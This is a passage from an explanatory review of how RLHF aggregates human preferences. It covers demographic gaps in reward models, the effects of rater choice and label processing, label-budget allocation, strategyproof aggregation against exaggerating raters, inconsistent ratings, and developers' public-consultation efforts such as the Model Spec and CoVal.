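Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used these ratings to check nine existing reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, against different groups. They turned each person's ratings into pairs and calculated the agreement rate, the share of a group's pairs that the reward model put in the same order as the person did. For each characteristic, they took the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. The table gives the range of these gaps across the nine models, and the number of models for which, in a statistical test, differences this large had less than a 1 in 1,000 probability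 of arising by chance.

| Characteristic | Gap in agreement (percentage points) | Models below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 3 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 6 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 1 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 5 |

The gap between the two most extreme groups exaggerates differences when some groups are very small. One model had a gap of 10.1 points between religions that could easily have been due to chance, while gaps of 5 to 8 points between locations were much less likely to be. The test also seems to treat each pair as independent, even though many pairs came from the same person, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears. Agreement would also be lower for a group whose members rate less consistently, even if the reward model represented their views well.

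The audit shows which groups existing reward models match, but finding out what caused the differences requires training models on different people's answers and comparing the results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues presented such an experiment in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* at the AAAI conference in 2026. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses that a model without safety training gave to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings and an average of 3.1 raters per response. Raters disagreed about 85% of the time.

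Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models with DPO, using equal amounts of data from each group compared, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and using white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.

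These differences show that the choice of raters affects the model, but they don't show which model serves people better. GPT-4o-mini judged all the models by one standard of emotional awareness, which may be closer to some groups' standards than to others'. Black and conservative participants were not asked whether they preferred the model trained on their own group's ratings.

How the researchers processed the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. The next table shows the change in toxicity compared with no fine-tuning.

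| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Average rating of each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating of each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, since keeping every rating worked 53% better than a majority vote. But averaging the ratings, which also removes disagreement, worked almost as well as keeping them all, so the gain may come mostly from keeping graded scores. Training on only unanimous answers may have done poorly because that training set contained only about 15% of the answers.

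### Spending a limited label budget

Human labels are expensive, so developers often have a language model guess what people would prefer. The guesses are more accurate for some people than for others, so developers have to decide whose real answers to buy. Ding, Gao and colleagues treat this decision as an aggregation problem of its own in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (October 2026) and propose a method called Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition.

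Each person i starts with guessed labels on M comparisons. The person's utility, U(i), is 1 minus the average squared error of those labels, so it measures how accurately the training data represents them. Buying a real label reduces the error on that comparison to zero. The developer then chooses which labels to buy, within the budget, to maximize

J = Σ w(i) × h(U(i) + ε), with h(u) = u^ρ / ρ, or log u if ρ = 0.

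The weight w(i) lets the developer favor a group, and ε is a small constant. With equal weights and ρ = 1, the formula maximizes average accuracy. Lower values of ρ give more priority to people the data represents badly, and a sufficiently negative ρ leads to the max-min choice, if that choice is unique.

The algorithm is greedy: it buys the label that raises J most, updates that person's utility, and repeats until the budget runs out. The value of a label is approximately

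(s/M) × w(i) × (U(i) + ε)^(ρ − 1),

where s is the estimated error of the guess. Since the true answer isn't known yet, several other language models estimate it. If the original model gives a 90% chance that someone prefers response a, and the other models average 40%, then s is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9², or 0.49. If they also average 90%, s is only 0.09.

The last factor is larger for people with less accurate labels. With ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, the values used in the main experiments, reducing the error by a given amount counts about 2.5 times as much for someone at 0.7 as for someone at 0.9.

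Ding and colleagues prove that the greedy rule finds the best set of labels according to its estimates. A person's existing labels never make another label for them more valuable, so choosing the best one now can't rule out a better combination later. But the proof doesn't show that the estimates are right. If all the language models are wrong about a group's preferences in the same way, s is small and the algorithm spends little on asking that group.

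In the policy-training tests, the method used true labels for 20% of comparisons and the language model's guesses for the rest. A model trained on guesses alone predicted preferences less accurately than one trained on every true label, and the method closed 75% to 86% of that gap. The best competing method closed 50% to 59%. However, the personas and their preferences were synthetic, and the "human" labels were answers already stored in the dataset. The absolute differences were also small, with the new method ahead of the best competing one by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, which implies that the whole gap was only a few points.

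The choice of whom to favor had little effect on the trained policies. Doubling the weight of a random tenth of the personas, with ρ = 1, directed over a third of the budget to them and made their training labels 9 to 10 points more accurate. But after training, every measure for personas in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points across four settings of the weights and ρ. In these tests, most of the benefit therefore came from finding the labels the language model had predicted incorrectly.

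### Exaggeration and the median

A larger and better-chosen sample doesn't help if people misreport what they want. Under the average rule, group B in the running example gets x, which it rates at 2. If its members instead report 0 for x and 10 for y, the averages become 5.55 for x and 6.40 for y, so y wins. Group B's real satisfaction rises to 6, while the population's real average falls from 6.05 to 5.40. Group A can respond by reporting 10 for x and 0 for y, which makes x win again. Once everyone exaggerates, the scores no longer show how strongly anyone feels.

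Medians are harder to manipulate than averages. Suppose five raters say how cautious an assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Both the average and the median are 5. If the last rater reports 10 instead of 8, the average rises to 5.4, closer to what that rater wants, but the median stays at 5. The rater could change the median only by reporting a number below 5, which would move it further from 8.

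This protection applies when raters are choosing a single number and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal. If the response with the highest median rating is chosen instead, a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose three raters give x scores of 9, 3 and 6, and give y scores of 8, 7 and 5. The medians are 6 for x and 7 for y, so y wins. The third rater prefers x and can make it win by rating it 10 instead of 6, which raises its median to 9.

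A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method for maximizing average satisfaction is strategyproof. They construct a case in which one dishonest rater makes the policy from the second method almost worthless. The rater gains a large influence over the result by pretending to care strongly about a feature of the responses that matters to nobody.

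Making a method strategyproof, so that no rater can gain by lying, can greatly reduce average satisfaction. With k raters, any strategyproof method can provably end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average, even with unlimited data. Random dictatorship, for example, is strategyproof because it picks one rater at random and uses only that rater's answer. Suppose each of 40 raters has a different favorite, which gives that rater a satisfaction of 10 and everyone else 0, while a compromise would give all of them 9.9. Random dictatorship never chooses the compromise, so average satisfaction is 0.25 instead of 9.9.

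Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this worst-case bound by assuming that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the policy can adjust every feature independently. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data.

The most a rater can gain by lying then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater. Under further assumptions, the policy also approaches the best average as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. One term in the error bound is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of raters, so if k doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same.

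Features of text are rarely independent; for example, an answer can't be both very short and very detailed. Using a median also limits the influence of sincere strong feeling along with exaggeration. In the earlier example with 80% of people at +1 and 20% at −10, the median is +1, so the change passes even if everyone is honest. The work is theoretical and doesn't show how often raters lie. Paid contractors may have little reason to lie, but an organized group in a public consultation about an AI system's behavior would have more.

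### Answers without a settled preference

Raters can also answer honestly without having a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether an answer reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times.

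Some people who have no opinion answer anyway to be cooperative. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording produces a different answer. People with stable views may also read the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking each rater twice won't reveal this, because both may answer consistently.

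Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM that the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of similar pairs. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request worded differently.

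The researchers classified 44 inconsistent PRISM cases with identical exchanges. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot. These figures cover only answers already found to be inconsistent, so they can't be generalized to all PRISM ratings. The classification also relied on judgments about which content people could plausibly care about.

Raters' inconsistency did not cancel out in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The verdicts after removal are not necessarily correct, because someone who rates every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent, and people who score near the top of the scale have less room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent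 raters would improve a reward model.

One reply to their argument is that a statistical model can allow for inconsistency. If someone chooses a over b in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference that is reasonable to train on. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when preferences vary because different considerations come to mind. They object to treating meaningless answers the same way and to learning from differences caused only by wording or order.

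Even random error affects some rules much more than others. Suppose everyone's real satisfaction with a response is 6, but each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The average rating is still about 6, but the 10% quantile of the ratings is about 3.4. A developer would wrongly conclude that a minority is dissatisfied. Averaging four independent ratings from each person raises the estimate to 4.7. Protecting the least satisfied people therefore requires more answers from each rater as well as more raters.

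### What developers report

Developers have published several attempts to consult the public, mostly about written rules for their models. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), people contributed to an online discussion on the platform Polis, and the researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles used to fine-tune a language model.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) covers a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, whose views the company compared with the Spec. OpenAI found that they largely agreed with it, and made changes based on some of the disagreements. The Spec serves as a shared framework for training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, so the public can influence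 training through it, but OpenAI decides which of the survey's disagreements lead to changes.

OpenAI researchers were more explicit about aggregation in a later dataset, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which provided the test cases for the disapproval veto core described earlier. They asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank four answers to each of up to 20 prompts. Participants also rated six criteria for a good answer, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the full version had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

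An answer's score on the full version is the sum, over all the criteria it meets, of

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4),

divided by the highest total any answer could achieve. The fourth root greatly reduces the influence of numbers. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2, or 10. One that a single participant writes and rates at 10 also contributes 10, because nobody else sees it. If eight people rate a criterion at 10 and eight at −10, it contributes nothing, just like a criterion that nobody cares about.

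A shorter version keeps up to four of the highest-rated criteria that don't conflict and scores an answer by the fraction of them it meets. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. In a follow-up study with 982 people, both versions predicted which of two answers a person chose a little over 60% of the time. They matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs.

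Hitzig and colleagues write that there is no single correct way to aggregate preferences. They describe CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, and warn that training a model to maximize its scores could encourage superficial answers and amplify harmful criteria. They don't say that OpenAI uses these formulas to train its products.

Much less is public about the reward models behind deployed systems. OpenAI reported in 2022 how many contractors it used for InstructGPT and how often they agreed. Developers do not appear to have published similar details about their current products, such as who the raters are, how many judge each comparison, whether majority votes replace individual labels, or how much weight each group's answers receive. An audit like the one by Li, Fang and colleagues requires access to the reward model's scores, so outsiders can't easily fill the gap that way.
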